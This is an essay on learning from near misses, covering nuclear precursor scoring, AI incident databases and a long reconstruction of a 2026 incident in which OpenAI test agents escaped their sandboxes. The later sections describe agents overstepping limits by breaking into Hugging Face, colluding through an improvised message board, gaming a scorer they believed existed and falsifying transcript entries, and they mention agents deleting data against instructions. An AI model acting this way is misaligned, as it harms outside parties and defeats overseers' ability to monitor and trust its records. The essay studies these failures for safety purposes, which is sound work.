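Suppose a valve sticks open and a reactor loses cooling water. The core will survive if the emergency pumps keep running, or if the operators notice the leak in time and close it off. The pumps fail once in 100 times, and the operators miss the leak once in ten. If the two failures are independent, the score is 1 in 1,000, which makes the event a significant precursor even though nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

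If a misleading gauge convinces the operators both that there is no leak and that they should switch off the pumps, the two protections fail together and the score rises to nearly one in ten. Committees argue at length about such assumptions. According to the NRC, a group of reactor safety advisers who reviewed early attempts to score two real events warned that the treatment of human error could greatly change the results.

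Analysts screened out 141 of the 165 event reports from nuclear plants in 2024 and studied the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005.

| Estimated probability of core damage | Events above this level, 1969–2005 |
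|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

Only 25 events fall between one in a million and one in 100,000, far fewer than in the next two bands up. Mild precursors probably weren't rarer than moderate ones, so analysts probably missed many of them or didn't pursue them.

The scores let the NRC combine both approaches, since it studies a single event closely to produce each score and then counts the results. By 1999 it had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC 1999). The National Academy of Engineering notes that the programme's main purpose is to measure the risk from all operating plants together over a period, not from any one plant. When accidents are too rare to count, near misses weighted by how close they came to an accident are a reasonable substitute.

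The method depends entirely on a good understanding of the ways a core can melt. It gives no score to events that lead towards a kind of accident nobody has identified. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of core damage and no shared account of the sequences of events that lead there, so a developer could rank its precursors only roughly.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

The best-known event in the files of the NRC's precursor programme happened before the programme existed. On September 24, 1977, the new Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, was running at about 9% of full power. A false signal closed a valve and cut off the water to one of its two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977), the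 relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open.

Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to the NRC. Within six minutes of the shutdown, the pressure was low enough for the hot water in the reactor to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, the tank whose level the operators used to judge how much water was in the system. Its gauge rose to the maximum while the reactor was losing water. After about 25 minutes, the operators realised that the valve was open and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was undamaged.

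Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, understood the danger. One of them, Kelly, told investigators that he heard about the event on the day it happened, according to the NRC. He discussed it with a colleague, Bert Dunn. Both had noticed that the operators cut off the emergency cooling water because the gauge read high. Dunn testified to the NRC that they shared this concern before Kelly wrote an internal memo on November 1, 1977. In February 1978, Dunn warned in writing that the same event at full power could quite possibly have damaged the core.

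The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island traced what happened to these warnings. A colleague had replied to Kelly that the operators had followed their training. The department that would have sent new instructions to the plants worried that leaving the pumps on might fill the system completely with water and damage it. It passed this question to another department and was still waiting for an answer when the accident happened. The NRC had also investigated Davis-Besse, but had not told other plants what the operators did wrong.

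On March 28, 1979, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor was nearly identical, as Devanney points out in *A Little Background*. This reactor was running at almost full power. The gauge rose again, the operators cut back the emergency water again, and nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours. About half the core melted. Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor during the Davis-Besse event, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two began almost exactly alike.

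The engineers' memos pointed to the danger about 17 months before the accident. They came from a close study of one harmless event, at a time when there was hardly anything to count. The scoring programme's first major report came out in June 1982, too late to warn of the accident. A score might still have helped in 1977, because the two engineers had a strong argument but no threshold that obliged anyone to respond, and their warning became one more technical query between departments.

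Davis-Besse appeared in the files again in 2002, when its safety equipment had several defects at once. When the NRC reviewed a later decade, which had 138 precursors, the 2002 case was still the most recent significant one.

### Do organisations learn from failures and near misses?

Davis-Besse is only one story. Two statistical studies tested more generally whether organisations improve after failures and near misses.

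Organisations usually get better with experience, but it was unclear whether they learned from their successes, their failures or both. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn* (2010) examined how organisations' past successes and failures in launching rockets into orbit each related to their later performance. The organisations learned more effectively from failures, and what they learned from failures also faded more slowly. According to *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), organisations that failed spectacularly often did better in the long run.

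This is weaker evidence against Safety-II than it seems, because Madsen and Desai compared failures that people had studied intensively with successes that people had mostly celebrated. After the Columbia disaster, a commission went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, as strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* recounts. Nobody does that for a launch that goes well. Their result shows how organisations behave, but not what they would learn if they investigated a sample of successes just as thoroughly. The study does support thorough investigation after a failure, and it suggests that the lessons from a major accident last, even if those from the Delta rocket did not.

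Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) asked the same question about US airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, the study that Georgetown University summarised. They used a statistical model for counts of rare events. The model compares each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines do not distort the result. If an airline learns from an event, it should have fewer accidents afterwards than its own record would predict.

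Airlines improved after their own accidents and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses they improved only when the danger had been obvious, according to *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) in The Daily Universe, the student newspaper of Madsen's university. Madsen told the paper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that the ones they consider benign may be "slipping through the cracks".

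Experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, whose summary Schneier reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, suggest why. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took more risk, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more cautious. The facts of the near miss could be the same in both cases. At Davis-Besse, most people who heard about the stuck valve took the first view, while Kelly and Dunn took the second.

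## Public databases of AI incidents

Nuclear plants report equipment failures to their regulator, and analysts can score each report. No regulator receives comparable reports from everyone who runs an AI system, so people who count AI failures mostly count news stories. The trends they find depend largely on how they count those stories.

### How the databases are built

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which depends on volunteers. When somebody submits an article, a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline mentioned 54 workers treated and another 24 sent to hospital, and the editors linked both articles to a single incident.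 A small group of 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is automated. A news service, Event Registry, groups articles that seem to cover the same event. Language models then sort each group into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. The software processes the news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat an article published a week after the first as a new event.

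Human curators compile the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Their inclusion criteria are broader than the OECD's criteria for an incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote the repository's definition, which requires that an event has become public and has at least potentially caused harm.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from reports in the AI Incident Database. Its researchers use a language model to classify each incident by cause, type of risk and severity. In March 2026 the tracker listed 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*).

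Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID, whose numbering has since reached at least 1783, a case listed in the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*. They also found 14,530 entries in AIM, of which 5,312 were hazards. The OECD's AIM website listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from September 14, 2026, but about 17,048 when its newest entry was from September 16. Removing or reclassifying old entries could explain the drop of about 581.

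### One event in two databases

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. The AI Incident Database's editors opened one record, *Incident 1604* (2026), and added later articles to it. By autumn the record held 12 reports, including a technical reconstruction from late September. The incident date has stayed at July 11.

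AIM has at least 11 entries that cover the same event, starting with the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026).

| Date of entry | Subject |
|---|---|
| July 20 | An AI agent breaches Hugging Face (OpenAI not yet named) |
| July 21 | OpenAI's models named as the cause |
| July 25 | The attack lasted several days; the FBI is involved |
| July 28 | Hugging Face and four other platforms |
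| July 28 | Hugging Face and a customer of Modal Labs |
| July 31 | OpenAI widens its investigation |
| August 6 | How the agents coordinated |
| August 10 | Escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot |
| August 19 | OpenAI pauses development for two weeks |
| August 23 | Escapes by models from three companies; Alabama investigates |
| September 6 | Agents take over a German programming wiki and attack Hugging Face |

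A monthly chart of these entries would show six in July, four in August and one in September. That drop mostly reflects declining news coverage of the attack on Hugging Face, which was over by July 13, rather than a decline in incidents. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is about a company's response, which the software classified as a separate incident.

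AIM's software counted one hack many times, but it also combined separate incidents into one entry and may therefore have undercounted them. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) covers events at four companies in a single entry, whereas the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) gave an Anthropic case from the same summer its own number, 1629.

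The AI Incident Database's count is cleaner, but it weights every incident equally. The Hugging Face hack counts as much as Incident 1503, in which name-reading software skipped and misannounced graduates at an Arizona college.

### What makes the totals rise

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to AI Index figures reported by the consultancy RockCyber. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, and neither adjusts for exposure. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that counts for past years also change as editors find old cases.

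Incident counts also depend on where editors choose to look. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, up from 109 in Atherton's previous roundup. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election had prompted Atherton to search the country's press and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 that Atherton grouped as political influence operations. Atherton (2026) explains this in *AI Incident Roundup* and tells readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, but a chart made from the downloaded data would not include that explanation.

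Mengesha and colleagues show how much a count can shrink when someone reads the entries. They searched AIM for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Many were duplicates, lawsuits over earlier deaths or general articles about the problem. Removing the duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

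In the AIID, the number of matches rose from two to 12. A language model also estimated how many instances of harm each record described, and its estimates totaled two for 2024 and at least 10,014 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two records that each covered many cases, one of which was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

Classification adds another source of error. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement score on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then tested eight language models against the labels the reviewers had settled on after discussion. In assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act, four of the models agreed with those labels less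 often than chance would predict.

Better instructions fixed most of this for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. However, the researchers developed the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result probably overstates the model's accuracy, and they plan to test it on new ones. They also intend to reclassify the whole database. That is sounder than applying the new instructions only to new incidents, which would create an artificial jump in every chart, but it could change published trends. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories designed before today's language models would put most current incidents under "other", while frequent revision makes the years hard to compare.

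### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to turn these counts into something like a rate. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period, then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. They call the trend "mitigating" if both grow but harm grows more slowly, and "escalating" if harm grows faster than exposure. They have two other labels for when exposure is falling, and they recommend not classifying a trend when the evidence is too poor.

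Their worked example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all American chatbot users, whose number they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025 and in about 8% by the end of the year.

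| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

They classified the trend as mitigating. When they simulated the uncertainty in their inputs, the trend came out as mitigating in 59% of simulations, escalating in 10%, and unclassifiable in the rest.

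Almost everything in the table depends on OpenAI's disclosures. The researchers assumed that rival chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, and OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals may well be too high. The incident databases contributed fewer than ten cases for 2025, too few to affect an estimate of 4 million.

The framework gives no usable answer for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. It would also miss a danger that rose and fell within a single period. Its most important limit for early warning, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it can't identify new ways for harm to arise, because an analyst has to know about a danger before writing a question about it.

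### Testing news counts against mandatory reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrowed methods from epidemiologists, who are used to incomplete data. They defined six phases for a type of incident, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. To identify the phase, they corrected the AIID's counts for reporting delays and, where they could, for exposure and press attention, then ran several statistical models. One was a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state, such as calm or crisis, from monthly data. Another detected changepoints, the dates when the average level shifts.

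They tested the approach on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days. They compared those reports with the AIID's news-based incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. They give the overlap as 85 months, although these dates span 74. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant.

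The AIID and California's collision reports put self-driving cars in the same phase in only 15% of months, when chance would produce about 10%. The AIID had no incidents in more than half the months, while California had at least one collision every month. The changepoint method found five shifts in the collision reports, and only two also appeared in the AIID's data.

The two sources would not have matched exactly even if both were perfect, because the AIID also covers other places and Tesla's driver assistance. But self-driving cars get a lot of press coverage, so if news counts can't track their collisions, they are unlikely to do better for failures that reporters rarely hear about.

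The researchers conclude that experts should determine the phase, using the models as one input. To show how, they read the AIID's reports on California and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023. This test is weaker than it appears because anyone who knows the industry already knows those dates. It also relies on reading individual cases rather than counting them.

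### Recording how agents fail

A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A general database can record that an AI agent destroyed data. *The Agent Incident Registry* also has fields for what triggered the failure, how independently the agent was acting, which part of the system was involved, what safeguards existed and whether anyone was harmed. Its curators collected 602 candidate events from 17 types of source and merged duplicates to reach 487 records by September 2026.

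They also recorded how each event became public, which turned out to matter a great deal.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that somebody reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of all the records, 38% involve actual harm, but that share depends mainly on how many security researchers publish their findings. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted.

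The same problem creates a misleading pattern in those 336 records. Actual harm occurred in 54% of the cases with fully autonomous agents and in 8% of the cases with simple assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant cases are reported flaws or demonstrations, in which harm is rare whatever the type of agent, so these records can't establish that autonomy is dangerous, though it may be.

The registry is more useful for checking safety tests for gaps. In all 1,054 test cases of InjecAgent, a test set for AI agents, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to find. An agent could pass every case and still delete a customer's database with no attacker involved, as happened in many of the registry's 92 failures of that kind. Finding this gap did not require calculating a trend or a rate.

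The mechanism fields can be no more accurate or complete than the public reports they are based on. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contained no information on whether safeguards had worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is blank in all 487. The curators' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

### Has a trend ever given the first warning?

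The best candidate is deepfakes, the second case that Abraham and colleagues studied. They analysed 296 incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. They then adjusted for press attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake", and for the availability of tools, measured by stars on eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After these adjustments, the changepoint method placed the shift in March 2022, about a year before the surge. The result held when they varied the main settings of their model.

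The March 2022 changepoint is weak as an early warning, though. Abraham and colleagues published the date in 2026, and nobody could have identified it in March 2022 because a changepoint becomes visible only once enough later data has accumulated. That same month, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender, so a prominent case had already exposed the danger by the time the trend changed. The adjustment for tools is also shaky, because GitHub stars measure programmers' interest rather than use.

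Other published trends have a similar weakness. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, but it describes the rise only after several years. Press coverage can also make a trend look better supported than it is. On February 2, 2026, Atherton published a roundup of 108 new incident IDs and wrote that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale that cited a "study". Atherton's statement may well be right, but it was one editor's interpretation of a batch of cases.

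The databases had little chance of warning about frontier AI failures in 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests, but only 2% of the incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative classified had happened before a system's deployment. By the time a company or a victim discloses such a failure, it is already a prominent case.

### The case for the databases

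Defenders of the databases accept most of these criticisms but argue that the totals are useful as a minimum. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm has to pass through six stages to enter a database: somebody must detect it, recognise AI's role, record it and report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half of all cases survived each stage, only one in 64 would appear. Atherton told TIME that all the reporting so far is a fraction of what people have experienced. Even a database with duplicates therefore probably understates most kinds of harm, and a regulator can use it to rebut claims that a harm never happens.

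A second argument for public databases is their breadth. The NTSB investigates crashes and drug regulators monitor medicines, but no equivalent body studies invented quotations in court filings or cloned voices in fake kidnapping calls. The AIID's batch for May to July 2026 includes cases of both, along with wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke. Atherton's search in Kosovo distorted the statistics but also preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored.

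The third argument is the strongest because it does not depend on the counts. Somebody who can fund five in-depth investigations needs a list of incidents to choose from, and the databases provide one. In February 2026, for example, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta even though she had told it to stop. That is a near miss with a cooperative witness who understands the technology, and an investigator could have started on it five months before the Hugging Face hack. The databases can also help after an investigation. If an investigator concludes that an ambiguous error message led the wholesaler's agent to delete its records, similar cases could show whether this had happened elsewhere, provided that somebody had recorded the error messages.

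## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

By the end of August 2026, three inquiries had used server logs and the agents' transcripts to reconstruct how a test at OpenAI ended in a break-in at Hugging Face. No other failure of a frontier AI system has received as much scrutiny. The inquiries also revealed what OpenAI's staff had noticed in the weeks before the break-in. Readers cannot learn how the break-in happened from the totals in incident databases.

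### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was a research prototype that it did not intend to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers can now use. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent is given software and must exploit a known security flaw in it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, which proves that the attack worked.

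According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the company had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to its customers' models in order to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, and should have had no contact with agents on other tasks. But all the agents could fetch software packages from one shared server.

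On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Some agents got past the isolation and reached the internet, and about 1,200 exchanged messages through the package server. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They exploited flaws in its systems and used login credentials that its customers had left exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in someone's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

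Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut off access on July 13. Three days later, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company did not know whose system it was, and had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it disclosed this publicly a day later (OpenAI, 2026).

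### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

Agents had been leaving each other messages since the spring. On May 12, during training, an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed for its task, so it left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI pieced this together after the hack, and its staff saw much less at the time.

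| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did | Distance from the attack on July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | OpenAI records no response | 46 days before |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | 14 days before |
| July 5 | The package server down, with an unauthorised administrator on it | Rebuilt the server, closed the flaws they had found, and resumed testing on July 7 | 6 days before |
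| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of access rights on the server | Began stopping ExploitGym within six hours | 8 days after |

The June alert was the best chance to prevent the attack. A day earlier, agents had gained administrator access to the package server, which the responders apparently didn't discover until July. But they did work out that agents in a hacking test were using the server as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They therefore knew about two of the main parts of the attack two weeks before it happened. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

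OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that people expect a hacking test to set off security alarms, so an employee who learns that an alert comes from such a test may consider it explained even when the agents are doing something the test was never meant to include.

The agents kept their administrator access, and late on July 4 their heavy traffic made the server unavailable. This time the responders found the unauthorised administrator, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Staff treated the outage as a security breach in one piece of software, and they handled that breach quickly.

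According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise that the message board existed or that the communication between agents mattered. The June responders had known about the board. As with the engineers' memos about the Davis-Besse reactor, the people who could have acted on the information did not receive it in a form that led them to act. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents had found another way to reach the internet.

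OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Three inquiries with different evidence

Hugging Face investigated with its own logs, used AI tools for much of the analysis, and published a technical account on July 29. That account contains lines of code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's 37-page report is almost all text (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face could trace the attackers' steps through its servers in detail.

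Hugging Face's evidence also helped identify the attackers. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored at Organization 1, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

Hugging Face's logs were less useful for explaining why the agents had come. On the day Hugging Face published its account, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in its datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That was a sensible reading of the logs, and it matched OpenAI's explanation at the time.

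OpenAI had far more material, including its training records, and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. OpenAI's inquiry is the only source for most of the warnings above. The company also worked out which conditions made the behaviour likely.

One factor was impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI had let them reason for longer. Agents that had a task they could not do and plenty of time to keep trying were the most likely to look for another way.

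Training had also encouraged this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through channels nobody had provided, and that training had reinforced this. The research prototype had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board. So the notes from May probably helped cause the July attack as well as being a sign of it, and an investigation in May could have removed some of the cause.

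Finally, OpenAI could run experiments. It reran ExploitGym after giving models the standing instructions and software that its customers' coding agents use. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level.

Researchers from outside OpenAI conducted the third inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities and behaviour in AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

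On the first visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They couldn't use these to estimate what share of agents joined the attack, because the set mostly left out agents that didn't. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, meant to find every agent that used the main message board during the incident. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

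More data also let them correct mistakes. They had thought that a recurring term in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, a coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task without attacking the software. They could have passed by submitting those strings.

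The agents did not submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not turned on any such check. Over the next two days, most of the activity on the board was about how to deceive this imagined scorer, and agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The outside investigators had not seen that report and had no mandate to check it. The investigators' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the agents continued for days after they had the answers. It relies on the agents' written reasoning, which can be misleading, but the messages between agents also support it.

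The agents already had the answers, so keeping the answers out of reach would not have prevented the attack, though it might have if the agents had wanted them. It would make more sense for OpenAI to remove impossible tasks or to give agents a way to report that a task can't be done.

The transcripts also explain how the attack grew so quickly. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents active on the board during the attack, and over 90% of them soon joined it. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave helping the other agents as a reason to take part. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, so that the others could use the results. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company trains agents to work together in some settings, which might explain this behaviour, but the investigators could not pursue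 that possibility.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, where the record of a step did not match what the agent had done. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out better-hidden falsifications, and their search had missed some cases that they found by other means.

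OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the records its graders and monitors use. Either it missed these cases or its graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators. This is among the most important findings for anyone who investigates AI incidents, because an AI agent may be able to edit its own transcript.

None of these findings could have come from an incident count.

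### How independent was the outside inquiry?

OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13 and to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six of these resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed.

METR had also proposed asking whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. All three questions were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the quality of its planned fixes.

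The time limit excluded a serious episode. Agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13 and had full administrator access to a research cluster by July 19. A model other than the two in the original test took part, using material that earlier agents had left behind. Platformer notes that this episode was outside METR's scope and that OpenAI's account of it is minimal.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private report to the company had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

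They needed that access because the transcripts were so long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each had been only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours to read them all, more than 30 working years. So the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, but the agents were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacker's deceptive use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was malicious.

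The investigators used agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They couldn't use the prototype behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the attack with one condition changed.

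In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the new details scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Critics online argued that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation had set its questions and could edit it, and that the investigators' access fell far short of the NTSB's. In an op-ed quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want Congress to create a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, as the NTSB can.

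The investigators replied to some of these points in advance. They wrote that OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice after they described gaps in the data, which they thought set "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

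The wider access clearly improved the inquiry, and its main findings about the agents are probably sound. But nobody from outside has been able to ask the on-call staff why they let the June run continue, or why their knowledge of the message board didn't reach the people who handled the July outage. Answers to questions like these can be valuable. After the death in Tempe, some of the NTSB's most useful findings were about Uber's supervision of its operators rather than its software. The inquiry is also a weak precedent for the cases that matter most, because the access depended on the company's permission and a company with more to hide can refuse.

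Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has a different objection. She thinks stories about rogue agents distract from OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering that could have prevented the incident, and that talk of the models' intentions lets the company avoid responsibility. The dates support part of her argument. OpenAI restarted a hacking test two days after discovering that an earlier run had taken over its server, and it still gave the agents a shared server they could use to reach the outside. But better isolation would not have revealed that training was rewarding agents for cheating and using unofficial channels, and customers' agents normally have internet access.

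### Would a count have given an earlier warning?

After the hack, OpenAI used AI to search the records of past training runs for behaviour like that which had led to it. In one run that contributed to the prototype, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. Cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common as a training run went on.

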